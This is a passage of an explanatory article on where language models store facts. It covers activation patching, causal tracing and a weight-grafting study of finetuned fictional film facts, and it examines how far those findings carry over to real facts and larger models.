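# Do findings about where language models store facts carry over from invented one-hop facts to natural data and larger models?

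## How facts are located inside a language model, and why researchers invent facts

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and nobody chooses where in the network a given fact ends up. A model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" must hold that fact in some form in its weights. Interpretability is the study of how such networks work internally. One of its long-running projects is localisation, which means finding the layers, parts or word positions of a model that are responsible for a behaviour, such as retrieving a fact.

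Much of this work uses facts that researchers made up. They teach a model that a fictional actor starred in a fictional film, then trace how the model retrieves the actor's name. Using invented facts makes the experiments easier to control, but leaves open whether the results hold for real facts, ordinary text and other models.

### From a sentence to a prediction

Almost all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Given the unfinished sentence "Keanu Reeves starred in a film with", the model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. If each word is one token, the sentence has seven positions. The model turns the token at each position into a vector, which is a long list of numbers.

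These vectors then pass through the layers. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, worked with models that have between 32 and 80 of them. At each position runs a residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe it as a shared channel through which the parts of the model exchange information. Each layer has two parts:

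- Attention moves information between positions. At "with", it compares the current vector with those at the earlier positions, gives each a weight, and adds a weighted mix of their contents. A layer makes several such comparisons in parallel, each in its own attention head.
- The feed-forward part transforms the vector at one position without looking at the others. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, explain a common reading of it as a memory, in which one set of weights detects patterns in the vector and a second set writes the content that belongs to each pattern.

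The update at one position in one layer is a plain sum:

new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

The vector leaving the last layer therefore equals the original token vector plus everything the layers added, so researchers can ask how much any single contribution mattered. The model then converts the vector at the last position, "with", into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The sentence has several true endings, including Sandra Bullock.

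Information in these models flows only from earlier positions to later ones. At "Reeves", the layers can add information about films or co-stars, but the model hasn't yet processed the words that show which is needed. At "with", it can use the whole sentence. A model could therefore retrieve the fact early, while processing the subject's words, or late, at the last word before the answer. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, a study of finetuned facts about fictional films, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) call these the enrichment pathway and the recall pathway.

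Localisation means choosing among many such places. Seven positions and 32 layers make a grid of 224 cells. Each cell has an attention output and a feed-forward output, so even this short sentence has 448 candidates.

### One-hop and multi-hop facts

Researchers usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. A fact of this form is a one-hop fact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) represents the fact that the Space Needle is in downtown Seattle as a triple (s, r, o), with the Space Needle as subject, location as relation and Seattle as object. The prompt supplies the subject and the relation, and the model must supply the object.

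Answering a multi-hop question requires chaining two or more facts. Biran and colleagues use the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", which combines (Imagine, performer, John Lennon) with (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono). John Lennon is called the bridge entity because he is the object of the first fact and the subject of the second. The prompt doesn't name him. The model may work out the bridge entity internally, or it may take a shortcut, for instance because "Imagine" and "Yoko Ono" often occur together in its training text.

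### Patching, knocking out and probing

Activation patching replaces an internal vector in one run of a model with the corresponding vector from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher saves the model's internal vectors from the Louvre prompt, then runs the Colosseum prompt with one vector replaced by its Louvre counterpart. If "Paris" becomes more likely and "Rome" less, the vector carries information about the landmark. Repeating the swap across layers and positions shows where that information matters.

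Patching locates only what differs between the two prompts. If the second prompt is the same sentence in Italian, patching finds where the model represents the language. If one prompt ends with "in the city of" and the other with "in the country of", it finds where the model selects which attribute of the landmark to retrieve. The results also hold only for the kinds of prompts tested.

The direction of the swap also matters. Suppose the model answers correctly in a clean run and fails in a corrupted one. Copying a clean vector into the corrupted run tests whether that vector is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying a corrupted vector into the clean run tests whether the original was necessary. These tests can give different results. If two parts of a model can each retrieve a fact alone, restoring either one brings the answer back, but breaking only one changes nothing, so neither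 looks necessary. If the model needs both parts, breaking either one makes it fail, but restoring only one doesn't bring the answer back. A study that runs only one of the tests can therefore miss parts the model uses to retrieve the fact.

Causal tracing, the version that Meng and colleagues introduced, corrupts the subject by adding random noise to its token vectors and then restores clean vectors one place at a time. It rests on two differences in the probability of the correct object:

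total effect = P(clean run) − P(corrupted run)

indirect effect = P(corrupted run with one clean vector restored) − P(corrupted run)

The total effect measures how much damage the noise does, and the indirect effect measures how much of that damage is repaired by restoring a single clean vector. Averaging the indirect effect over many facts gives one value per place. A clean vector from layer 20 contains whatever layers 1 to 19 computed in the clean run, so a high value there doesn't by itself show whether layer 20 retrieves the fact or passes it along. Nief and colleagues raise this objection, and their method, weight grafting, swaps weights between two models instead of vectors between two runs.

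Knocking out a part, or ablation, means overwriting its output with zeros or with its average over many texts. If the model then fails, the part was necessary for the answer. But Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeros can push the model into states it does not normally enter, in which case the failure may reflect general disruption. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup parts that become active only when the usual one fails, which makes the usual one look less important than it is. Some parts are also necessary for uninteresting reasons. For example, a model that cannot combine "Keanu" and "Reeves" into one name will fail on every question about the actor. To exclude such cases, *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) also requires specificity, meaning that an intervention on the parts responsible for one fact in one task should not affect other facts, or the same fact in other tasks.

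Probing examines a model without interfering with it. For many actors, researchers collect the vector at one place, such as the last word of the actor's name at layer 12. They then train a small classifier, the probe, to predict a property such as nationality from these vectors. If the probe succeeds on actors outside its training set, the property can be read from the vectors. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that this does not establish that the model uses the information.

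Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, place these kinds of evidence on a ladder from causal inference. Probes support claims of association, while patching and ablation support claims that changing a vector changes the output under the tested conditions. Neither kind of evidence is enough to show that a researcher has found the mechanism behind the behaviour, or that it will operate on new kinds of input.

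### Three strengths of claim

Localisation claims also differ in strength, and this affects what it would take for them to transfer, that is, to hold in another setting. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what it means for two models to have the same mechanism. Trott's minimal standard is that both models contain something that performs the same function, wherever it is located. The weakest useful claim about facts is of this kind, for example that a model can retrieve facts about an actor before the text indicates which fact is needed.

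A stronger claim also specifies a position in the text, such as the last word of the subject's name, or a depth in the model, given either as a layer number or as a fraction of the total layers. Layer 16 is halfway up a 32-layer model but a fifth of the way up an 80-layer model, where halfway is layer 40. The same experiment on the smaller model therefore leads to different predictions about the larger one, depending on whether the result is described as "layer 16" or "the middle layers".

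The strongest claim names a specific part, such as the feed-forward part of layer 17 or a particular attention head. A claim about a numbered head is unlikely to hold across separately trained models because, as Trott notes, the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Two models with the same design and training data but different random starting weights may use different heads for the same job. Within a single model the numbering is fixed, so researchers can reasonably ask whether the parts that retrieve an invented fact also retrieve a real one. Claims about the kind of part (attention or feed-forward) fall in between, since every standard transformer has both.

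Trott lists other ways mechanisms might correspond, including when they emerge in training and how they connect to other parts of the model. Most claims researchers make about facts concern function, position or a named part.

### Why researchers invent facts

A natural fact is a true fact about the real world that the model normally learned in pretraining, the first long training run on a very large text collection. Researchers rarely know what text a model was trained on, and *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) notes that it is very difficult to establish how often a given fact occurs in the pretraining text. A model may have processed the fact thousands of times, in many wordings and alongside related facts from which it could guess the answer.

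An invented fact removes most of this uncertainty. It can be about made-up entities or be a false claim about real ones, such as that Keanu Reeves starred in *The Departed*. Researchers can teach it to a trained model through finetuning, a shorter round of training on chosen examples, or they can train a small model from scratch on only invented facts. When they finetune, they also keep a copy of the original model so they can compare the model before and after it learned the fact.

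Inventing facts also helps to exclude answers that the model had already memorised or could guess. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) used a language model to generate fictional entities, such as universities that resemble the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and paired each at random with a real object, so that only the association is new. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also had a strong model attempt each question without the fictional document that answers it, and their multiple-choice tests used only the questions it could not answer.

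Inventing facts lets researchers control how often each one appears in the training data. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) made some fictional people appear often and others rarely, to imitate the uneven coverage of real-world text. It also separated new facts about entities already familiar to the model from facts about entirely new entities.

Finally, invented facts help researchers separate recall from reasoning. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) generated biographies of fictional people with six attributes each, including birthplace, university and employer. No attribute follows from another, so a model cannot deduce the answer. For each person, they kept some sentence patterns out of training and used them for testing, so that reciting a memorised sentence would not count as knowledge. They also justified the set-up by saying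 that, according to earlier work, small models trained on such biographies store and use knowledge in a similar way to large language models, but that claim needs separate evidence.

### What could break transfer

External validity is the degree to which a finding holds outside the conditions in which researchers obtained it. Even a well-designed experiment can have little of it. Trott gives the example of cognitive science, where heavy reliance on English speakers from Western, industrialised countries puts general claims about the human mind in doubt. The problem is harder for language models in one respect, because researchers have not agreed on what a representative sample of models would be. Nief and colleagues note limits of this kind in their own work, which used a synthetic task, only one-hop facts, and relatively small models.

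The settings differ in at least six ways.

| What differs | Typical experiment with invented facts | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| How the model learned the fact | Brief finetuning, or training a small model from scratch | Pretraining on a very large text collection |
| Number of exposures | Chosen by the researcher, often equal for all facts | Unknown and very uneven |
| Wording in training | A limited set of sentence templates | Free prose in many styles |
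| Form of the question | Close to the training sentences | Any phrasing, often within a longer text |
| Number of hops | One | One or more |
| Model | One or a few, up to several billion weights | Many families, often much larger |

Where a model retrieves a fact could plausibly depend on whether it learned the fact in finetuning or pretraining, and on how often and in how many wordings it saw the fact. A model being finetuned already has mechanisms for retrieving facts about actors and films. It may come to retrieve the new fact through those mechanisms, or training may make some quicker adjustment that produces the right answer. In pretraining, the model has to develop the mechanisms while it learns the facts. A model that sees a fact only a few times, always in the same wording, may memorise the sentence, and could retrieve it through a different mechanism from a fact that it can express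 in many ways.

The phrasing of a prompt matters because the model processes text from left to right. In "Keanu Reeves starred in a film with", the subject comes before the relation, whereas in "Who starred in a film with Keanu Reeves?" the relation comes first, so the model has everything it needs to select the answer by the time it processes "Reeves". Rewording a prompt could therefore change a finding about word positions even if the weights store the fact in the same place.

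If a model answers a chained question by resolving the bridge entity internally and then using it to look up the second fact, the second lookup must use layers above those that produced the bridge entity. The model may then be unable to retrieve a fact that it finds in its lower layers when asked directly, unless its upper layers can retrieve it too.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists the transfer of conclusions between model families as an unresolved question. Most research has studied only a few families, especially transformers, so it is hard to tell which findings are specific to one design and which apply to language models in general.

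## Fictional films and actors: tracing finetuned facts by swapping weights

In a weight-grafting study presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Nief and colleagues taught four small language models about invented films. They then looked for the weights and word positions that produced the new answers. Most of their experiments use invented facts in fixed sentence templates. One repeats the main test with Wikipedia articles about real films, so it is a small test of whether the findings carry over to natural data.

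### Why patching is hard to interpret here

Activation patching overwrites whatever earlier layers added to a vector. Suppose a finetuned model completes "Keanu Reeves starred in a movie with" with an invented co-star, but the original model does not. A researcher copies the original model's vector at "with" into the finetuned model, which then no longer predicts the co-star.

Nief and colleagues explain why this result is ambiguous. A copy inserted at an early layer may have removed information that attention later uses to select what to retrieve from "Reeves". A copy inserted at a late layer may have erased the co-star's name after attention had already retrieved it. The same failure could therefore mean that a layer retrieves the fact, helps the model find it, or only passes it along. The invented fact can also re-enter the computation after the patch, because the layers above the patch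 still use finetuned weights and the vectors at the earlier words still come from the finetuned model.

### Swapping weights instead

Weight grafting leaves the vectors alone and changes the weights that act on them. In the version that Nief and colleagues call dynamic weight grafting, a mask γ sets which weights the model uses for each part and each position:

weights of part c at position t = original weights, if γ(c, t) = 0

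weights of part c at position t = finetuned weights, if γ(c, t) = 1

Here c is one of the model's weight matrices, such as a feed-forward matrix in layer 12, and t is a position in the text. Earlier grafting methods used a mask with one value per weight for the whole text, which produces a single hybrid model. The dynamic mask varies with t, so the model can process "Reeves" with finetuned weights and the next word with the original ones.

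Nief and colleagues run the model on one token at a time and change its weights between tokens. At each position they store the keys and values, the vectors that attention uses at later positions. If the finetuned weights add information about a co-star to the vectors at "Reeves", that information is still available at "with", even if the model processes "with" using the original weights.

Grafting can reveal only what finetuning changed. If attention could already fetch co-stars before finetuning, swapping in the finetuned attention weights may make little difference, even if the model relies heavily on attention to recall the fact. Grafting also requires a copy of the model from before it learned the fact, so researchers can't use it on facts learned in pretraining when they have only the finished model, as is often the case.

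### One invented film, word by word

An invented film might be called *Copper Lantern* and star Keanu Reeves and Meryl Streep. During finetuning, the model processes sentences such as "Keanu Reeves starred in Copper Lantern with Meryl Streep". The main test prompt is "Keanu Reeves starred in a movie with", and the correct next token is "Meryl". Because the prompt omits the film's title, the model must assign a higher probability to the co-star from finetuning than to the real co-stars it may associate with Reeves from pretraining.

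The test of the enrichment pathway sets the mask to 1 for every part of the model at "Keanu" and "Reeves" and to 0 everywhere else. From "starred" onwards, the model therefore runs on the original weights, which were never trained on *Copper Lantern*. If it still predicts "Meryl", the finetuned weights must have added information about Streep while processing Reeves's name, and the original weights could extract it.

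The test of the recall pathway sets the mask to 1 only at the last word, "with". The model processes Reeves's name as it did before finetuning, so the vectors at his name contain nothing about the invented film. If the model answers correctly, the finetuned weights at "with" can retrieve the co-star from an ordinary representation of Reeves.

A third graft uses finetuned weights at both places. Its complement uses them only at "starred in a movie", to check whether the model has another route to the answer. With seven positions, there are 2⁷ = 128 ways to graft whole positions. Gemma, one of the four models, has 18 layers, so switching the attention and feed-forward parts separately at each position and layer gives 7 × 18 × 2 = 252 switches and 2²⁵² combinations. Nief and colleagues acknowledge testing only a small subset of the possible grafts.

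### Three datasets and four models

Each dataset starts from 1,000 records. A record lists a film, two actors and details such as genre, city, release year and box-office takings.

- **Fake films, real actors:** a program generates the titles, and the actors come from a list of people with Wikipedia pages.
- **Fake films, fake actors:** a program generates the actors' names as well.
- **Real films, shuffled casts:** both the films and the actors exist, but the pairings are false.

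Ten templates turn each record into text, giving about 10,000 texts per dataset. Five templates read like the opening of an encyclopedia article, and five are questions with answers or one-line announcements. The models trained on these texts for up to ten passes, so a model could process the same invented pairing dozens of times.

| Model | Weights | Layers | Recall pathway alone |
|---|---|---|---|
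| Gemma 1.1 2B | 2.2 billion | 18 | Strong |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.23 billion | 16 | Strong |
| Pythia 2.8B | 2.8 billion | 32 | Weak |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 48 | Weak |

The test prompts closely resemble the training text. One prompt asks "Who starred in a movie alongside Keanu Reeves?" and begins the answer with "An actor named". A training template asks who stars in a movie with the first actor and begins the answer with the same three words. The models therefore had to retrieve a fact in almost the same form they had learned it in, which is easier than using it in unfamiliar text.

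Nief and colleagues count a prediction as correct if the right token is among the model's five most likely next tokens. They chose top-5 accuracy because grafted models often give high probability to common words such as "the", and because a name can start with different tokens, such as "Rob" or "Robert". They report that other cut-offs change the scores but not the pattern.

Top-5 scoring is generous. Of five randomly sampled predictions from Gemma's last-token graft, four count as correct, but the correct name ranks first in only one, with a probability of 71%. In another, the correct name, "Uta", counts because it ranks fifth, with a probability of 0.8%, while "John" has 90%. A high score therefore shows that the graft made the co-star's name much more likely than usual, but the model may still normally produce a different name.

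### Which words are enough

The table gives the results for the main test prompt, with fake films and real actors.

| Positions with finetuned weights | Words in the example | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First actor's name | "Keanu Reeves" | Partial in some cases; enrichment strongest in GPT-2 XL |
| Last token | "with" | 53% in Gemma; also strong in Llama, weak in GPT-2 XL and Pythia |
| First actor's name and last token | "Keanu Reeves", "with" | Close to the fully finetuned model in all four |
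| Everything except those two | "starred in a movie" | Near zero in all four |
| Everything except the last token | "Keanu Reeves starred in a movie" | Near zero in Gemma, Llama and Pythia; much higher in GPT-2 XL |

Using finetuned weights only at the first actor's name and the last token was consistently almost enough to retrieve the second actor, but using them only at the words in between was not. The latter could in principle have worked, because attention at "movie" can already read from "Keanu Reeves". Finetuned weights there could retrieve Streep, and attention at "with" could then read the result.

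Nief and colleagues describe the two pathways as necessary and sufficient. More precisely, the two together are close to sufficient, and at least one of them is necessary. This does not mean that each is necessary, or that each is sufficient on its own in every model.

The evidence that enrichment can work alone is weaker than the evidence for the other pathway. In Gemma, Llama and Pythia, accuracy stayed near zero when every word except the last had finetuned weights. Whatever information those models had added at "Keanu Reeves", the original weights at "with" could hardly use it to answer this prompt. GPT-2 XL is the main exception. The finding that either pathway can work alone therefore describes the four models as a group better than it describes any one of them.

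In the main prompt, "with" is both the last token and the preposition that goes with "starred", so either property could explain its importance. Nief and colleagues separated the two with the question prompt, whose last word, "named", is not part of the phrase that states the relation. The last token mattered there too, which suggests that "with" matters because of its position.

Other prompts also included the film's title. Using the finetuned weights only at the title did not restore the answer, but using them at both the title and the last token worked better than using them at the last token alone. Using them at the title and the first actor's name gave inconsistent results across models. A film fact involves two actors and a title, and the model can evidently use more than one of them as a starting point. The main prompt doesn't show this because it mentions only one.

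### What changes between models and training runs

Nief and colleagues suggest that recall is stronger in Gemma and Llama because these newer models have more expressive attention, which lets them extract a fact even from a name that finetuned weights have not enriched. They also suggest that GPT-2 XL's enrichment pathway may be strong because the model has more layers.

Four models are too few to settle either explanation. The two with strong recall are newer and shallower, with 16 and 18 layers against 32 and 48, and they also differ from the other two in activation function and training data. The method of encoding word order is less likely to be the cause on its own, since Pythia uses the same one as Gemma and Llama but has weak recall. The results do rule out the general claim that small language models retrieve finetuned facts at the last word, because only half of the models in the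 study do.

By contrast, the results were similar across the three datasets, which surprised the researchers. It apparently made little difference whether the model had encountered the actors before, or whether the new fact contradicted a real cast list. This is encouraging for transfer because it suggests that the pattern doesn't depend on made-up names.

The shuffled casts are a weaker test of overwriting than they may seem, because a prompt that omits the title does not directly set a real film's false cast against its true one. It calls for any co-star of the first actor, as it does with the fake films. All three datasets also use the same kind of templated text, so their agreement is weak evidence that the results hold for other kinds of writing.

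The training recipe mattered more. Finetuning small models on narrow data made them lose some earlier abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Nief and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a learning rate one tenth as high, so that each step changed the weights less. They also removed weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero, and added 10,000 examples of web text and film reviews. The overall pattern held, but each pathway on its own recovered less of the finetuned model's accuracy. This suggests that the finding that one pathway can be enough depends partly on intensive, narrow training, and is less robust than the finding that the two together are enough.

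### Which parts carry out the recall

Grafting whole positions shows where in the sentence the finetuned weights matter, but not which parts of the layers are responsible. To identify those parts, Nief and colleagues separated learning the facts from learning the task's format, since finetuning teaches both at once. A model finetuned to name co-stars may answer better partly because it has learned that a name should come next.

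The experiment uses two kinds of trained model to separate the effect of learning the facts from the effect of learning the sentence format. A task model learned from sentences of the same form about other actors and films, while a relation model learned the facts being tested. If swapping in some of the relation model's weights improves the answers of a model that has already learned the task, the gain comes from the facts rather than the format.

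The relevant parts include one that the previous description of attention left out. After an attention head has mixed the contents of earlier positions, a matrix called the output projection, or O, converts the mixture into the vector that attention adds to the residual stream:

attention output = (weighted mix of earlier positions) × O

One experiment by Nief and colleagues used the reversal curse, in which a model that learns only that Werner Herzog starred in a film with Nicolas Cage often fails to name Herzog when the prompt starts with Cage. They finetuned one model on sentences in a single order and another on both orders, then grafted parts of the second into the first at the last token. Both models were trained on the same kind of sentence, but only the second learned the pairing in both directions.

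In Gemma and Llama, swapping only attention's output projection and the feed-forward weights worked nearly as well as swapping all the attention and feed-forward weights. The rest of attention, which determines which tokens the model attends to, made little difference. Most of the effect came from the last quarter of the layers (the last four of Llama's 16 and the last four or five of Gemma's 18).

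The output projection was more important than the researchers had expected. Without it, the feed-forward parts lost 29% of top-5 accuracy in Gemma and 41% in Llama. The researchers had also expected one feed-forward matrix to dominate, either the one that reads from the residual stream or the one that writes back to it. Each recovered some accuracy when paired with the output projection, but good performance required both. GPT-2 XL and Pythia had weak recall in this experiment too, so the evidence about which parts matter comes only from Gemma and Llama.

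In a further experiment, Nief and colleagues combined the original model with a task model and a relation model. At the last token, the later half of the layers used the task model's attention with the relation model's output projection and feed-forward parts. Adding the task model's attention at the first actor's name brought top-5 accuracy to 63% in Gemma and 34% in Llama. Adding its feed-forward parts there instead gave about the same result as grafting only at the last token.

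In this experiment, none of the weights at the first actor's name came from a model that had learned the tested facts, so the gain from attention there cannot be enrichment with the co-star's name. Instead, finetuning on this type of sentence had changed how the model prepares an actor's name for later use. The apparent pathway for recalling a fact is therefore partly an adaptation to training on thousands of similar sentences. A model that learns a single film fact from a long and varied text has much less opportunity to adapt in this way.

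### A disagreement about attention and feed-forward parts

A 2023 study by Geva and colleagues found that knocking out attention harms the extraction of a fact more than knocking out feed-forward parts does. Late feed-forward parts play a larger role in the grafting results. Nief and colleagues attribute this difference to method, since knocking out parts deletes computations and grafting does not.

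That is plausible, but the two studies also measured different things. A knockout tests whether the model needs a part. If attention at "with" cannot read from "Reeves", the model has no access to the subject and will fail, whether or not finetuning changed any attention weights. A graft tests whether the changes from finetuning are located in a part, while the rest of the model continues to run. Attention could therefore be necessary for recalling every film fact and still contain very little that is specific to *Copper Lantern*.

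The labels add to the confusion because the output projection belongs to attention, so knocking out attention's output also removes the projection's contribution. Nief and colleagues found that this projection matters a great deal. Together with the late feed-forward parts, it holds most of what the model newly learned, provided that the rest of attention is already suited to the task.

The studies also used facts of different origin. Geva and colleagues studied facts learned in pretraining, and Nief and colleagues studied facts learned in finetuning. Neither study varied the method and the origin of the facts separately, so comparing the two cannot show whether the method or the origin accounts for the disagreement.

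### The test on real films

To move beyond templates, Nief and colleagues finetuned Gemma on twenty Wikipedia articles about films released after the model, along with five rephrasings of each article written by a language model. This gave them 120 texts, compared with about 10,000 in each templated dataset. The facts were true and the wording was more varied. The researchers then repeated the position grafts.

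The main pattern held. Using finetuned weights only at the first actor's name and the last token gave accuracy close to that of the fully finetuned model, while using them everywhere else did no better than the original model. Each pathway alone recovered some of the accuracy, but less than it had with templated text. Because these effects were weak, the results include top-50 accuracy as well as top-5.

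Top-50 accuracy can detect a small rise in the probability of the right name, but it is also easier to score well on by guessing. A model that has only learned to expect a first name can fill many of the 50 places with common names such as Michael or Jennifer. The score is therefore meaningful only when compared with the original model's top-50 accuracy. The other positions did not beat that baseline, which indicates that practice with the format did not produce the effect by itself.

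A film's release date doesn't guarantee that the facts were new to Gemma. Studios announce casts long before a film comes out, so Gemma's training text may have mentioned some of these pairings. The order of names in an article can also affect the result because of the reversal curse. The researchers controlled that order in the templates but not in the Wikipedia articles.

Nief and colleagues conclude that their results generalise beyond templated data. The experiment supports this for the claim about positions in Gemma. When it changed the wording and replaced false facts with true ones, the same two places in the sentence still mattered most. But it still used facts learned in finetuning, questions that needed only one fact, and a model with 2.2 billion weights.

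The study ran this test on Gemma, which has one of the study's two strong recall pathways, but not on GPT-2 XL, which has the strongest enrichment pathway. Grafting whole positions also does not show whether the output projection and the late feed-forward parts play the same role for the Wikipedia facts, so the study's most specific finding still rests on templated sentences.

### How much twenty films can show

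Nief and colleagues give the number of articles but not the number of test items, and they report no error bars. If each film supplied one question, there were twenty. The uncertainty in a score depends on the number of independent items, n, and the share answered correctly, p:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 60% correct has a standard error of about 11 percentage points with 20 items and 1.5 points with 1,000. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors on either side of the score. The intervals below use the Wilson method, which adjusts this calculation for small samples. The scores are illustrative, not results from the study.

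| Illustrative score | Share correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 60% | 39% to 78% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50% to 69% |
| 600 of 1,000 | 60% | 57% to 63% |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| 8 of 20 | 40% | 22% to 61% |
| 0 of 20 | 0% | 0% to 16% |

Asking several questions about each film would help less than the row for 100 items suggests. Five questions about the same film draw on the same article and its rephrasings, so a model may get all five right or all five wrong, depending on how well it learned the pairing. If that happened for every film, 100 questions about 20 films would provide no more information than 20 questions, one per film.

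Twenty films are enough to detect a very large difference. If one graft restored 18 answers and another restored none, the intervals would be far apart. Testing both grafts on the same films would strengthen the comparison further, because differences in difficulty between films would not affect it. The difference between the two key positions and all the others could be large enough to detect with twenty films.

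Twenty questions are too few to detect smaller differences reliably. If the last-token graft had answered 8 of 20 Wikipedia questions correctly, the interval would run from 22% to 61%, which includes the 53% that Gemma reached with templated text. That result could not establish that recall is weaker for natural articles. A sample of this size also could not show whether enrichment or recall matters more for these films, unless the gap were large.

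A larger test is feasible. Nief and colleagues finetuned a model in 6 to 12 hours on a single graphics processor, and each grafting experiment took 10 to 90 minutes. With 400 new films and one question about each, a score of 60% would have an interval of about 55% to 65%, narrow enough to measure how much each pathway weakens when the text no longer follows a template.

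## Real-world facts: what activation patching finds in pretrained models

Researchers who study facts learned in pretraining usually have no earlier copy of the model to graft from, so they replace internal vectors or block attention in a single model. Their results are the obvious comparison for the film experiments because the facts are true and the models learned them from ordinary text, although the researchers test those facts with much less ordinary sentences.

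### Real facts in fixed sentences

Most of this work uses CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records that Meng and colleagues built from real entities in WikiData. Each record pairs a true fact with a false answer for use in editing experiments, hence the name. Each relation has a few handwritten templates, such as "{} plays the sport of", which are filled in with a subject like "LeBron James". The facts are natural, but the wording is about as uniform as in the film experiments.

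Researchers also keep only the facts that the model gets right, and some require the answer to be a single token. The first filter is sensible, since nobody can find where a model retrieves a fact it doesn't have, but it limits the results to facts the model knows well enough to state in a short, fixed sentence.

A correct answer may also be a guess. The whole dataset has only 749 different objects, and many prompts contain clues, such as a name typical of one country. Meng and colleagues found a prompt for which GPT-2 XL seemed to rely mainly on the word "performing" to guess that the subject played the piano.

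### The early site in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues ran causal tracing on 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, could complete. In the clean run, the model gave the correct object an average probability of 27.0%. In the corrupted run, noise on the subject's tokens reduced this to about 8.5%. They report the average drop, called the total effect, as 18.6 percentage points.

When Meng and colleagues restored clean vectors one at a time, the most effective place before the end of the prompt was the last token of the subject, around layer 15. This early site was the new finding. In "The Space Needle is in downtown", that token is "le", because the model splits "Needle" in two. The average indirect effect there was 8.7 points, so restoring one vector out of several hundred repaired almost half of the damage. They call a second site, at the last word of the prompt in the last layers, unsurprising,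 because the model computes its prediction from the final-layer vector at that position, so restoring that vector must bring back the original answer.

They then restored the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts separately. Restoring a single output had almost no effect, so they restored the outputs of ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, the feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs only 1.6. At the last word of the prompt, attention was more important.

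A clean vector may only pass information along, so Meng and colleagues also tested restoring one while keeping the feed-forward outputs above it frozen in their corrupted state. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of it. Freezing attention produced no similar gap. The feed-forward parts in the middle layers therefore change the subject's vector in a way the model needs to produce the answer.

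From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that the feed-forward parts of the middle layers store facts about a subject and add them at the subject's last token, and that attention then copies them to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any given fact.

Some facts don't fit the averages. For "Windows Media Player", the first word, not the last, triggered the decisive lookup, and for "Mitsubishi Electric" the word "Electric" hardly mattered. The two sites also appeared in two larger models, GPT-J with 6 billion weights and GPT-NeoX with 20 billion. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found them again in newer models, but *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that attention plays a larger part than the feed-forward layers in Qwen models.

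### Three steps from subject to answer

Causal tracing shows where a vector can restore an answer, but not how the information gets from the subject to the end of the prompt. Geva, Bastings and colleagues followed that movement in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). For each model, they used about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that it answered correctly. They blocked attention from the last position to chosen earlier words, across a window of layers, and measured how much the probability of the answer fell. They describe recall as a three-step process.

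**The feed-forward parts of early layers add many attributes at the last subject token,** whether or not the prompt is about them. Geva and colleagues converted the vectors at this token into words, as if they came from the last layer. For "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 words also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Zeroing the feed-forward outputs in ten early layers reduced that share by about 88%, while zeroing the attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%.

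**The relation reaches the last position.** Blocking attention to the words outside the subject lowered the answer's probability by 35% to 45%. This effect peaked in earlier layers than the effect of blocking attention to the subject.

**Attention extracts the answer.** Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the answer's probability by up to 60%. In GPT-2 XL, the model's answer was the top word in at least one attention update at the last position for 68.2% of prompts, and in at least one feed-forward update for 31.3%. Just before attention extracted it, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector. Attention therefore selects one attribute from many rather than copying the most prominent one.

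Geva and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in the method. Information may already have moved between words before the blocked layers, and converting an intermediate vector into words gives only an approximate reading of it, especially in early layers. In the extraction analysis, almost a third of prompts also had no attention update in which the answer ranked first.

The order of the last two steps has held up in newer models. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) patched the vector at the last word between prompts about relations such as capitals and languages. For example, the original prompt might ask for the capital of France. If patching in the vector from a prompt about the language of France makes the model answer "French", the vector controls which relation the model applies. If patching in the vector from a prompt about the capital of Japan makes it answer "Tokyo", the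 vector controls the specific answer.

In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, control over the relation began at layer 10 and control over the answer at layer 20. Across four models, the gap was 10 to 16 layers. The size of the gap depended on the success rate that counted as control, but control over the relation came first at every cut-off Agarwal tried. These prompts were templates too, and several of the eight types tested grammar, such as plurals and past tenses, rather than facts.

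### Editing a fact is a different test from tracing it

If the feed-forward parts of the middle layers store facts, changing them should change what the model answers. Meng and colleagues tested this with Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. It treats one feed-forward matrix W as a lookup table that turns a key vector k, which stands for the subject, into a value vector v, which holds information about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME finds a value that makes the model answer "Paris" and then inserts it:

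new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

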